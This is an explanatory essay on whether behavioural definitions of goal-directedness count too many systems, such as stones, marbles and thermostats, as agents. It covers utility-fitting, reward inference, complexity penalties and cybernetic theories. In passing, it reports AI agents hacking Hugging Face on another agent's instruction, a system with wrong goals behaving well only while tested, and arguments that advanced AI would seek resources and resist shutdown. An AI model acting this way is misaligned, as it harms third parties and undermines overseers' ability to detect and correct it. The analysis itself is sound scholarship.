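# Do behavioural definitions of goal-directedness count too many systems as agents, and can intrinsic criteria fix this?

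## What it means to say that too many systems have goals

Goal-directedness is the property of being directed at an outcome. People readily attribute it to one another and to animals, and more hesitantly to plants, thermostats and computer programs. Philosophers, biologists and engineers disagree about what makes a system goal-directed. Under behavioural definitions, whether a system has a goal depends only on how it acts or would act. Critics object that these definitions count too many systems as goal-directed, including thermostats, marbles that settle at the bottom of bowls, and even stones.

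Goal-directedness is one part of agency, and the part that causes most of the difficulty. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and adopts four conditions for it from earlier work in philosophy. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal.

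The question matters more in practice now that AI systems act on their own. Knowing a system's goal helps people predict what it will do in untested circumstances. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a drone, which can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal, and of an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a goal that another AI agent had supplied. If the word "goal" applied equally to every object, learning that a program has one would not help an engineer predict such behaviour. A definition that is too strict could instead miss the wrong goals in a system that seems to work well. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with the wrong goals could still behave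 well in a test if behaving well happened to serve them. Its designers would want a definition that recognises those goals before the behaviour changes.

### A mouse in a grid

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a running example that can illustrate all the basic terms of the debate. A mouse starts in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then moves left or right.

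The mouse's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each move for each thing the mouse can observe. The mouse might go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, choose a direction by coin toss, or always go left. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better. In this case, the number is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. A policy's expected utility is its average score under this function. Going toward the cheese with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Tossing a coin scores 0, and so does always going left, because the cheese is on the left half the time. Always going toward the cheese scores 1, which is higher than any other policy, so it is the optimal policy for this utility function.

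An observer can estimate the mouse's policy by watching enough trials. Because a utility function can't be observed this way, the observer has to propose one and check how well the policy fits it. The observer must also decide beforehand to treat the left-or-right move as the mouse's decision and the cheese as a candidate goal. Such choices about boundaries, variables and candidate goals are part of what Abel and colleagues call a reference frame.

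*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds ice to the grid. A quarter of the time, the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, and gives the mouse a chance to learn this. A mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of going right will carry on. Nobody could have told the two mice apart by watching them before the change. How a system would behave under other conditions can therefore matter as much as its past behaviour.

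### Behavioural, operational and mechanistic definitions

A behavioural definition decides whether a system has a goal from what it does, or would do, without looking at how it works inside. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow gave an early and influential statement of this approach in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. They examined an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output related to its input, but ignored the object's structure. They counted active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A mechanistic definition instead requires a particular kind of internal state or process, such as a stored representation of cheese that guides a mouse's legs.

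An operational definition of goal-directedness gives a test or measurement for establishing it, which may or may not look inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues offer an operational definition that is also behavioural. They follow Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and ask how much better than chance one can predict the mouse's moves by supposing that it is optimising for cheese. The coin-tossing mouse scores 0 on their measure, the mouse that approaches the cheese four times in five scores 0.19, and the mouse that always approaches it scores 0.69. Rosenblueth and colleagues' definition was behavioural but, they conceded, too vague to have much operational meaning. They kept the concept of purpose because they found it useful. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025)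 discusses a mechanistic operational test, in which Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained classifiers on the internal activations of AI models and took sparse training signals as the mark of goal-directedness.

Researchers can also combine behavioural tests with evidence from a model's internals. Arghal and colleagues asked a language model to steer to a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, and compared its moves with the optimal policy. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and used them to recover a rough map of the model's position and the goal's location. The model's moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Someone looking only at behaviour could take that decline as a sign that the goal had weakened, but the larger mazes may simply have been harder to solve.

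A definition of goal-directedness overgenerates if it counts systems that should not count, and undergenerates if it leaves out systems that should. Kenton and colleagues illustrate overgeneration with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, so a definition based only on results would count that as its goal, yet the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A mouse that has lost its sense of smell illustrates undergeneration. It may wander at random however hungry it is, and a test based on success would then miss its goal. Stricter criteria that exclude the rock may also exclude the mouse. Both criticisms assume an independent judgement about which systems should count, so a critic who makes either one needs to explain the basis for that judgement.

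### Three complaints under one name

The charge of overgeneration covers three complaints that call for different answers.

The triviality complaint is that behavioural definitions count every system as goal-directed. Abel and colleagues remark that an observer could say a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. In the grid example, if getting the cheese and missing it both have value 0, all policies earn the same amount, so every policy is optimal, including the coin toss. Any behaviour therefore satisfies a definition that requires only that some utility function fit the behaviour.

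The simplicity complaint is that very simple systems qualify. It can still apply to a definition that avoids the triviality complaint, that everything qualifies. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded the roulette wheel, which its makers design to be purposeless, and the clock, whose orderly movement heads for no particular final condition. They included a torpedo that seeks its target. A critic who thinks a torpedo is far too crude to have goals cannot accuse them of admitting everything, and needs a reason for setting a stricter standard.

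The indeterminacy complaint is that one system qualifies for too many goals at once. Even if the mouse has a goal, Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether it wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether it wants to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later, and whether its goal is instead to stave off hunger. More generally, the observed behaviour may fit both a goal made up of the conditions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and a rival goal that adds one more condition. The problem arises in practice with the language model that Arghal and colleagues studied. In one set of grids, they placed a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal square in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves took it toward the key. The key could be interpreted as a second goal or as a distraction from the only one.

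Answering one objection may not answer the others. Ruling out utility functions that value all outcomes equally excludes the all-zero function, but thermostats would still count as having goals. Requiring memory or planning would exclude the thermostat but would not settle exactly what the mouse wants. One can also consistently accept that thermostats have goals and hold that a definition covering everything is useless.

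### The test cases

Arguments about overgeneration rely heavily on examples, and each of the following puts pressure on definitions at a different point.

- A stone rolling down a hill ends up lower than it began, on any hill. Rajcic and Søgaard have a stationary version, a "cheese-craving stone" that takes the mouse's place in the grid. It cannot move, so its best possible performance and its actual performance are the same.
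- A marble in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever on the side one releases it, and rolls back there after a push. It reaches one outcome from many starting points, and gravity and friction account for all of it.
- Thermostats come as a pair. The working one switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, while the other is stuck on and keeps heating whatever the temperature. Abel and colleagues use a close relative of the faulty one, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, and note that one can still describe it as having the goal of setting the room to 20°.
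- A heat-seeking missile, a descendant of the 1943 torpedo, corrects its course by the direction of a heat source. It may chase a flare instead of an aircraft, which leaves room for argument about what it was seeking.
- A bacterium swims toward sugar. It has no nervous system, but it is alive, and it makes and repairs the parts with which it swims.
- A candle flame melts the wax that the wick then draws up as fuel, and so helps to maintain the conditions for its own burning. Few people would say that it is trying to stay alight.
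- A lookup table copies a chess engine by listing, for every possible position, the move that the engine would make. The table would be far too large to build. If it existed, it would play exactly as the engine does without considering a single line of play. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns of this kind of case: anyone who infers agency from outward performance alone risks mistaking mimicry for the real thing.
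- A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its policy is typically frozen once training ends, so it carries on as before even if its actions come to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish the finished policy from the training process that shaped it, and they draw the same distinction between a thermostat and the thermostat together with its designers.
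- A language-model agent is a language model that somebody has connected to tools or to a simulated world and set to work on a task step by step. Its instructions can state a goal in plain words, which leaves open whether anything in the model corresponds to them.

### What "intrinsic" can mean

One common way to avoid counting stones and thermostats as agents is to say that their goals are only extrinsic, given to them by a designer, user or observer, whereas a mouse has goals of its own. Writers use "intrinsic" in at least three senses, which makes this contrast less clear.

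In the organisational sense, a goal is intrinsic if the system's present internal organisation determines it. Rosenblueth and colleagues contrast a gun with a target-seeking torpedo. Someone can use a gun for a definite purpose, but the same gun can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself performs. They call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because it carries a mechanism that directs it to the target. In this sense, the torpedo's goal is intrinsic even though engineers installed the mechanism. This use of "intrinsically" fits poorly with Rosenblueth and colleagues' own method, which sets internal organisation aside.

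In the self-producing sense, a goal is intrinsic if it arises from the system's own activity and serves the system itself. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces this contrast between organisms and artefacts to Aristotle and Kant. A knife gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, while an organism's own activity tends toward its growth, survival and reproduction. By this standard the torpedo's goal is extrinsic, since hitting the ship does not benefit the torpedo. Nahas cautions against confusing this sense of "intrinsic" with the one applied to properties, where an intrinsic property is causally independent of outside forces. An organism can have intrinsic purposes even though it always depends on food and air.

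In the causal-perspective sense, a goal is intrinsic only if it exists for the system as a causal unit, apart from any observer's description. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, develops the idea with simulated organisms that had to catch falling blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Fifty populations evolved for 60,000 generations, and thirteen reached perfect performance, with brains of at most eight elements. Albantakis compares two of the successful brains. In one, signals run only forward, from sensors to motors. In the other, two inner elements also feed back on each other. She applies a measure from integrated information theory called Φ, which is roughly the information a system loses when it is divided into parts in the least damaging way. The forward-only brain has a Φ of zero, so on this theory it is a cascade of switches, and an observer may draw its boundary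 anywhere. The two linked elements have a Φ above zero and form a unit with its own boundary.

An observer would describe both creatures as trying to catch the small blocks. Albantakis considers this description useful to the observer but not evidence that the creatures have goals. She does not attribute goals even to the integrated creature. On her account, a system must be a causal unit to have intrinsic goals, but it also needs many more mechanisms than two linked elements can supply. A heat-seeking missile is classified differently under the three senses. Its goal is intrinsic in the organisational sense and extrinsic in the self-producing sense. Whether it meets even the first requirement of the causal-perspective sense depends on how its circuits are wired, which observing its flight would not reveal.

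## Why any behaviour can be described as pursuing some goal

The triviality complaint can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. For any policy that fixes what to do in each situation, one can write down a utility function that this policy maximises and other policies do not. Excluding utility functions that value all outcomes equally therefore does not answer the complaint.

### A utility function made to fit

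A history is a complete record of what a system observed and did, in order. Let π be a policy that fixes one action for each situation, where the situation may include everything that has happened so far. Now define a utility function over histories:

*U*π(*h*) = 1 if every action in the history *h* is the one that π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A system that follows π produces only histories worth 1, so its expected utility is 1. No history is worth more than 1, so π is optimal. Any policy with some chance of departing from π has the same chance of producing a history worth 0, so its expected utility is below 1. The proof uses no facts about the environment, so it holds in every environment.

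The table shows these functions for the mouse in the grid. Four histories are possible there, and a mouse that does not act randomly has four possible policies. Each row gives the utility function constructed to fit one policy.

| Policy | Cheese left, mouse left | Cheese left, mouse right | Cheese right, mouse left | Cheese right, mouse right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the cheese | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
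| Away from the cheese | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is an ordinary goal, getting the cheese. A mouse that always goes left has an expected utility of only 0.5 under that row, but it gets the maximum of 1 under its own row. The mathematics of expected utility gives no basis for calling the top row a real goal and the third row a fake one.

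A policy that involves chance, by contrast, is optimal only if the mouse is indifferent between the moves it chooses among at random. In any one situation, a mouse that goes left with probability *q* has an expected utility of *q* times the value of going left plus (1 − *q*) times the value of going right. This is linear in *q*, so it is highest at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1 unless the two values are equal. A rule against utility functions that are indifferent to the mouse's moves would therefore exclude a mouse that tosses a coin and admit all four policies in the table. It would also exclude a mouse that goes toward the cheese four times in five, which looks more goal-directed than one that always goes left.

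### Shah's argument about coherent agents

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to criticise a line of reasoning about advanced AI. The reasoning starts from coherence arguments, which show that certain patterns of choice lead to needless losses. Suppose a man with a cup of tea will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for tea. He then has tea again and is three pence poorer. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency rules, including one that excludes such cycles, chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some writers on AI inferred that a sufficiently intelligent system would avoid these losses and therefore pursue goals. They expected it to seek resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost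 any goal.

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), accepts that an agent who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better, but he denies that this implies goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* gives his argument two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore cannot imply goal-directedness. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else, but few people would say that it has a goal.

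Defenders of coherence arguments can count the tea drinker's three pence as a loss only by assuming that he cares only about which drink he ends up with. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021), Katja Grace imagines an airline boasting that it has pumped a passenger for money. The passenger has paid to end up back at home, but she is untroubled because she wanted the trip. The twitching creature, as AI Impacts describes it, might likewise care about whole histories rather than its state at any one moment. An observer who sees an agent return to where it started cannot tell whether it has lost anything without already knowing what it values.

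Both responses to Shah accept the mathematics but dispute how much follows from it. Grace holds that coherence arguments do imply some force toward goal-directed behaviour. Another reply appeals to training. Developers usually judge an AI system by its results, and a system that spent its time running in circles would do poorly, so training would tend to remove any preference for doing so. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI systems, but it depends on how people build them and doesn't follow from consistency alone. Similarly, every deterministic policy maximises some utility function, so a definition of goal-directedness needs a further condition.

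### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to work out what an agent wants by watching it. Stuart Russell named this problem inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which gives a number for each step, and looks for a policy that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from the policy. Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for this in 2000 and pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, just as every policy of the mouse is optimal if getting and missing the cheese have equal value.

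Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, under which all policies do equally well, but not a step-by-step version of the made-to-fit function, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the observer saw it do in that situation and 0 otherwise.

More observation settles some of the remaining ambiguity. If two rewards favour the same policy in one environment, an observer can often tell them apart by watching how an optimal agent acts in other environments. Rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor represent the same preferences, so the observer doesn't need to distinguish them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) identifies a worse ambiguity, which arises when the agent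 may be bad at getting what it wants.

They represent an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The observer sees only the policy *p*(*R*) and has to work back to the pair. Their theorem is that for any policy π and any reward *R*, some planner yields π when given *R*. The proof takes one line: let the planner return π whatever reward it receives. Even someone who knows an agent's policy perfectly can therefore rule out no reward function at all. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese fits each of these descriptions:

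- It wants cheese and chooses well.
- It wants nothing, and its planner sends it toward the cheese regardless.
- It values each step toward the cheese for its own sake and always takes the step it values most.
- It wants to avoid cheese and reliably picks the worst way of doing so.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest description does not settle which goal the mouse has. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so no planner-reward pair can be much simpler than the policy it yields. Describing the mouse as wanting nothing takes only the policy and a few extra symbols, and so does describing it as valuing its own steps, so both descriptions are about as short as any can be. Reversing the sign of the reward and of the planner also takes only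 a few symbols, so describing the mouse as hating cheese and failing to avoid it is about as simple as describing it as liking cheese and finding it.

For human beings, Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible description is more complicated than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person's wants and weaknesses has to specify how strong each weakness is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and this bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Anyone giving a sensible account would have to explain that difference, but someone who only copied out the policy would not.

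The theorem bears most directly on the complaint about indeterminacy, because it shows how many incompatible goals fit one pattern of behaviour. It also shows that an observer needs further assumptions to identify the goal. Because people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Behavioural definitions commonly include one of these, that the system is fairly good at getting what it wants. This rules out the interpretation that the mouse hates cheese, but not the reward constructed to fit its behaviour, which the mouse pursues with complete success. To exclude that reward, a definition has to restrict what can count as a goal.

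### Allowing only goals about states of the world

The made-to-fit function assigns value to what the system does. One could instead require goals to concern the state of the world, such as the temperature of a room or the position of a piece of cheese, regardless of how the system brings that state about.

This restriction does exclude some behaviour. Consider a system that can be in state A, B or C. At each step it can stay where it is or move to the next state in the circle, and it always moves, going from A to B to C and back to A. Suppose its goal gives each state a fixed value, and at each step it receives the value of the state it is in. If A is worth 3, B 2 and C 1, then cycling yields an average of 2 per step, while staying at A yields 3.

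The same reasoning works for any values that are not all equal. A system that reaches a highest-valued state and stays there collects that value at every step. A cycling system never collects more than that, and it collects less at least once in each round. The only state-based goal for which cycling is optimal is therefore one that values all three states equally, and every other behaviour is optimal for that goal too.

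The same test excludes Shah's twitching robot, provided that its limbs keep returning to the same positions and that it could have lain still. But it also wrongly excludes a night watchman who walks round three rooms until morning, whose goal is that no room should go unchecked for long. He can be counted again if the description of a state is expanded to include the time since he last looked into each room.

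That enlargement has no obvious stopping point. Suppose a state includes the system's previous position as well as its present one. We can then assign 1 to "was at A, now at B", "was at B, now at C" and "was at C, now at A", and 0 to every other state. Cycling scores 1 at every step and staying put scores 0, so one step of memory is enough to make cycling a goal. If states record the whole past, every made-to-fit function becomes a function of states, and the restriction excludes nothing. How much the restriction excludes therefore depends on which variables the observer chooses, which is one example of a wider dependence on frames.

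Even if states are described in little detail, the stone still counts as pursuing a goal under this restriction. If lower positions on the hill have more value, rolling to the bottom is optimal, because stopping or climbing would leave the stone in a position of less value. This goal depends only on the stone's position. The thermostat stuck on "heat" also counts, with the goal of making the room as hot as it can.

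A stone that lodges in a hollow halfway down has not reached the lowest point, but it still achieves a less demanding goal that assigns 0 to the summit and 1 to every other position. Anything that leaves its starting state at the first opportunity and never returns does as well as possible on a goal of this kind. Restricting goals to values over states therefore rules out some systems that keep returning to earlier states, such as the watchman, but almost none of the objects that go somewhere and stay there.

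### Penalising complicated goals

Another repair is to require that a goal be much shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains. A function made to fit a policy fails this test because it contains a full copy of the policy. Listing everything a mouse does and then saying that it wants to do those things explains nothing about its behaviour.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, built this idea into a definition of agency. She wanted an AI system to be able to pick out its user from everything else in the world and to work out what that user values. Her measure has two parts. One is the probability that a policy drawn at random would serve the utility function *U* at least as well as the system's own policy π does. The other is *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

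−log₂ Pr[a random policy does at least as well as π by *U*] − *K*(*U*).

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the system, the first part of the score is 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. If the utility function takes 6 bits to write down, subtracting them gives a score of 4. The zero utility function always fails this test because every policy does equally well by it, so the first part is 0 and the score is negative.

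Suppose the mouse makes one left-or-right choice in each of 200 different grids, and a random policy tosses a coin for each grid. Only one policy in 2²⁰⁰ finds the cheese every time, so a mouse that does so earns 200 bits. If describing the goal of getting cheese takes 50 bits, its score is 150. After only 20 grids the score would have been −30, so a short run of successes is not enough. A mouse that follows an arbitrary list of 200 lefts and rights also earns 200 bits, under a function made to fit its choices. But a program for that function has to contain the list, which takes about 200 bits to write out, so the mouse's score is slightly below zero.

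The measure has worked so far, but it fails for the mouse that always goes left. "Go left as often as possible" is a very short goal, and a coin-tossing policy has only a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of achieving it perfectly, so the mouse with a fixed habit counts as just as much of an agent as the one that tracks the cheese. The problem is that comparing behaviour with coin-tossing makes every regular pattern look like an achievement, including patterns that a very simple mechanism would produce.

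One can instead draw policies at random in a way that favours simple ones, so that a policy whose shortest program has *K*(π) bits is drawn with probability at least about 2 to the power −*K*(π). The system's own policy always counts among those that do as well as it does, so the first part of the score is at most about *K*(π). A system with a very simple policy therefore cannot score highly for any goal. This excludes the mouse that always goes left, the twitching robot, the cycling system, the stone and the marble, and gives the thermostat a few bits at most. Made-to-fit functions do not give more complex systems a high score either, because such a function is about as long as the policy and the two parts of the score cancel.

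However, the penalty excludes too much if only length counts. "Do whatever best serves *U*" is itself a short description of a policy, only slightly longer than the description of *U*. A perfect chess player would get almost no credit, because a few lines of code can search every possible continuation and choose the best move. The cheese-tracking mouse would lose its 150 bits for the same reason.

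Kosoy addresses this in a related definition by counting computation as well as length. Her measure of a policy's cost, *C*, combines the length of the program with the time and memory needed to run it and to prepare it beforehand. The program that searches every line of chess is short but would take an absurd amount of time. One that plays well quickly has to contain a great deal of knowledge about chess, or needs long training to acquire it. A policy π then has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and a set of prior beliefs about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well satisfies

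*C*(π′) ≥ *C*(*U*) + *D* + *g*,

where *D* is the cost of specifying the beliefs. In words, the goal has to be cheap to state and expensive to achieve. Kosoy later concluded that a version without computing costs can work in principle too, because no program at all can compute the best policy for an agent whose environment might follow any computable law.

Goals that are simple to state and easy to achieve fail this test, and so do goals that merely restate the policy. The definition is still behavioural, so a lookup table that copies a chess engine's moves gets the same score as the engine.

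Kosoy's approach also assumes competence. A mouse that always finds cheese does no better than any other policy at avoiding it, so it gets no credit for that goal. This settles what simplicity left open in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but only by adopting a normative assumption of the kind they describe. As a result, a mouse that wants cheese but has lost its sense of smell scores close to zero. Maximum-entropy measures, such as that of MacDermott and colleagues, are instead based on how well a proposed goal predicts what the system does.

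The numbers also depend on the programming language. A goal that takes 50 bits in one language may take 500 in another that has no convenient way to refer to cheese. The difference between any two general-purpose languages has a limit, because a program in one can begin with a translator for the other. But the translator may be very long, and as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, one could design a language in which any chosen description is a single symbol. They regard the question of which languages are reasonable as a long-standing open problem. Kosoy's version, which also counts computing time and memory, requires choosing how many bits of program length a given amount of either is worth.

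For systems with very high scores, these choices hardly matter. If changing the language moves a score by at most 100 bits, a score of 10,000 bits of goal-directed intelligence changes by at most 1%, but a score of 20 bits could end up anywhere from −80 to 120. Thermostats and bacteria have short policies, so their scores are low enough that the choice of language can determine whether they count as goal-directed.

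## Goals as flexible and persistent behaviour

A definition can also restrict how a system reaches an outcome without restricting the outcome itself. A falcon will fly toward a vole from any corner of a field, and will change course if the vole runs or a tree is in the way. According to one of the oldest modern theories of goal-directedness, to have a goal is to behave like this.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow began this tradition in 1943. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their paper to wartime work on a device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961 and 1977) developed the idea. People call it the cybernetic theory or, in Nagel's term, the system-property theory.

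### Plasticity and persistence

The theory's two conditions can both be stated without words such as "goal" or "purpose". Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.

Braithwaite gave a formal version in *Scientific Explanation*. Let *e* be the system's own state at the start and *f* the field conditions, meaning everything in its surroundings that affects what happens next. Together they determine a chain of events *c*(*e*, *f*). Let Γ be a type of outcome, such as catching a vole. The variancy φ is the set of field conditions under which the chain ends in Γ:

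φ = {*f* : *c*(*e*, *f*) ends in Γ}.

The behaviour is plastic with respect to Γ if φ has more than one member, and the more varied the circumstances in φ, the more plastic it is. The falcon's variancy includes voles to the north and voles to the south, but probably not voles that are already underground.

Persistence concerns disturbances along the way. In its simplest form, Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) involves two quantities. Disturbances can change *a*, and the system can change *b* in response. Let *G* be the set of pairs (*a*, *b*) for which the outcome holds. Suppose a disturbance changes *a* to *a*′, which would take the system out of *G* if *b* stayed the same. The system is persistent over a range of disturbances if, for every such *a*′ in the range, *b* changes to some *b*′ that puts (*a*′, *b*′) back in *G*.

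Suppose a room at 20° loses heat at 1 kilowatt and its heater supplies 1 kilowatt on average. Opening a window raises the loss at 20° to 2 kilowatts. The room would cool if the heater's output stayed the same, but a working thermostat restores the balance by keeping the heater on for twice as much of the time. If the heater can supply at most 3 kilowatts, the system is persistent for losses of up to 3 kilowatts.

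The thermostat works by negative feedback, in which the difference between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled in this way, but they thought some purposeful movements happen without continuous correction. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the strike once it has begun. The strike is plastic, because the snake aims at wherever the frog is, but it is hardly persistent.

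Sommerhoff's version, which he called directive correlation, covers both cases. The vole's present position helps determine both where the vole will be in two seconds and where the falcon will fly. These later events are directively correlated with respect to capture if the falcon reaches the vole and would also have reached it had the vole started elsewhere within some range.

### The case for the theory

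The theory identifies a property shared by a falcon and a heat-seeking missile, which anyone can test for by moving the target or adding an obstacle. It also covers cases where talk of minds seems out of place. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) reports Nagel's example of the human body keeping the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. Nagel also gives the example of a tadpole developing into a frog. He rejected the view that goal-directedness always involves an intention or something like one, because nothing in the tadpole's genetic material usefully resembles a desire.

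A system also does not need a designer to be goal-directed on this theory. Tugby notes that a working torpedo assembled by accident could still count, because goal-directedness depends on how the system is currently organised. A designer's intention is not enough either. He cites Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, on a weapon that turns out to be organised to kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer wanted. Tugby adds that appealing to the designer would explain one goal by another, since an intention is itself directed at an outcome.

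Evolutionary history is also unnecessary, and it can point to the wrong goal. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial lights could show that they are keeping the light around them constant. But the behaviour may have evolved because of a benefit that merely correlates with the light level. Wright thought this benefit was a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha considers avoiding predators more likely. A biologist can find out what the plankton are tracking without settling that dispute.

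Nagel also used the observability of behaviour against Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist who held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program controls it. Nagel objected that nobody sees the program, so people must judge goal-directedness on other grounds. Okasha finds this unconvincing because it confuses how people find out that a process has a goal with what gives it one. His reply applies to behavioural definitions generally, because plastic and persistent behaviour could be excellent evidence of a goal without being what makes a system have one.

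"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) described a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in 1950 that this description covers almost anything, including a clock that runs for years and then breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve. He also pointed out that people search for things that aren't there, and an absent object can't send signals to guide the search. Taylor thought that when we say someone acts with a purpose, we are saying something about what that person wants and believes.

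Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that the same observable behaviour should receive the same description whatever produces it. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if a mechanical control system were steering instead of a driver. This is a good answer to the demand for wants and beliefs. The conditions of plasticity and persistence also exclude the clock, because it would have stopped at a different moment if somebody had jolted it a week earlier, but neither this reply nor those conditions help with the search for an absent object.

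### The marble and Nagel's independence condition

The marble in a bowl satisfies both conditions, provided that no push sends it over the rim. So does a thermostat that is stuck on, although the room may settle at a different temperature from the one on the dial. If the heater supplies a constant 3 kilowatts, the room warms until it loses heat at the same rate, perhaps at 30°, and stays there. If the room starts at 35°, it cools to 30°. If somebody opens a window for ten minutes, the room returns to 30° after the window is closed. More generally, anything with a stable equilibrium is plastic and persistent with respect to that equilibrium.

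The marble's behaviour is not active, as Rosenblueth and colleagues require, because the marble gets its energy from the hand that lifts or pushes it rather than supplying the energy itself. But they also classed a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls energy that stays outside it. By this criterion, a vulture soaring in search of carrion would not count as purposeful until it flapped its wings.

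Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added a different condition he called orthogonality. The quantity that a disturbance changes and the quantity that compensates for it must be able to vary independently, apart from the mechanism that links them in this particular system. Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure but says it is meant to exclude outcomes of simple physical law, such as the marble coming to rest.

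For the marble, the disturbed quantity is its distance from the centre and the compensating quantity is the force that pulls it back. If the marble has weight *w*, the bowl is part of a sphere of radius *r*, and the marble is a horizontal distance *x* from the centre, the force along the surface is *wx*/*r*. The marble cannot be off centre in this bowl without a force pulling it back, so the two quantities are not independent.

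In a room with a working thermostat, the disturbed quantity is the temperature and the compensating quantity is the heater's output. The heater could be on or off in a cold room or a warm one, but the thermostat's wiring turns it on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. The thermostat therefore passes, as Nagel intended, since he wanted his account to cover inanimate systems too. In the room with the stuck thermostat, the heater's output never changes. Heat loss to the outside compensates instead, but physical law ties that loss to the temperature, so the faulty system fails, as the marble does.

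| System | Disturbed quantity | Compensating quantity | Can they vary independently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Position | Force toward the centre | No |
| Marble, described differently | Position | Velocity | Yes |
| Working thermostat | Room temperature | Heater output | Yes |
| Thermostat stuck on | Room temperature | Heat lost to the outside | No |

The second row is a problem for Nagel. At any moment a marble can have any combination of position in the bowl and velocity, and after a push to the right its velocity changes until it is moving back to the left. If we count velocity as the compensating variable, the marble qualifies as goal-directed after all. We can therefore apply Nagel's condition only after choosing the variables, which is part of choosing a frame.

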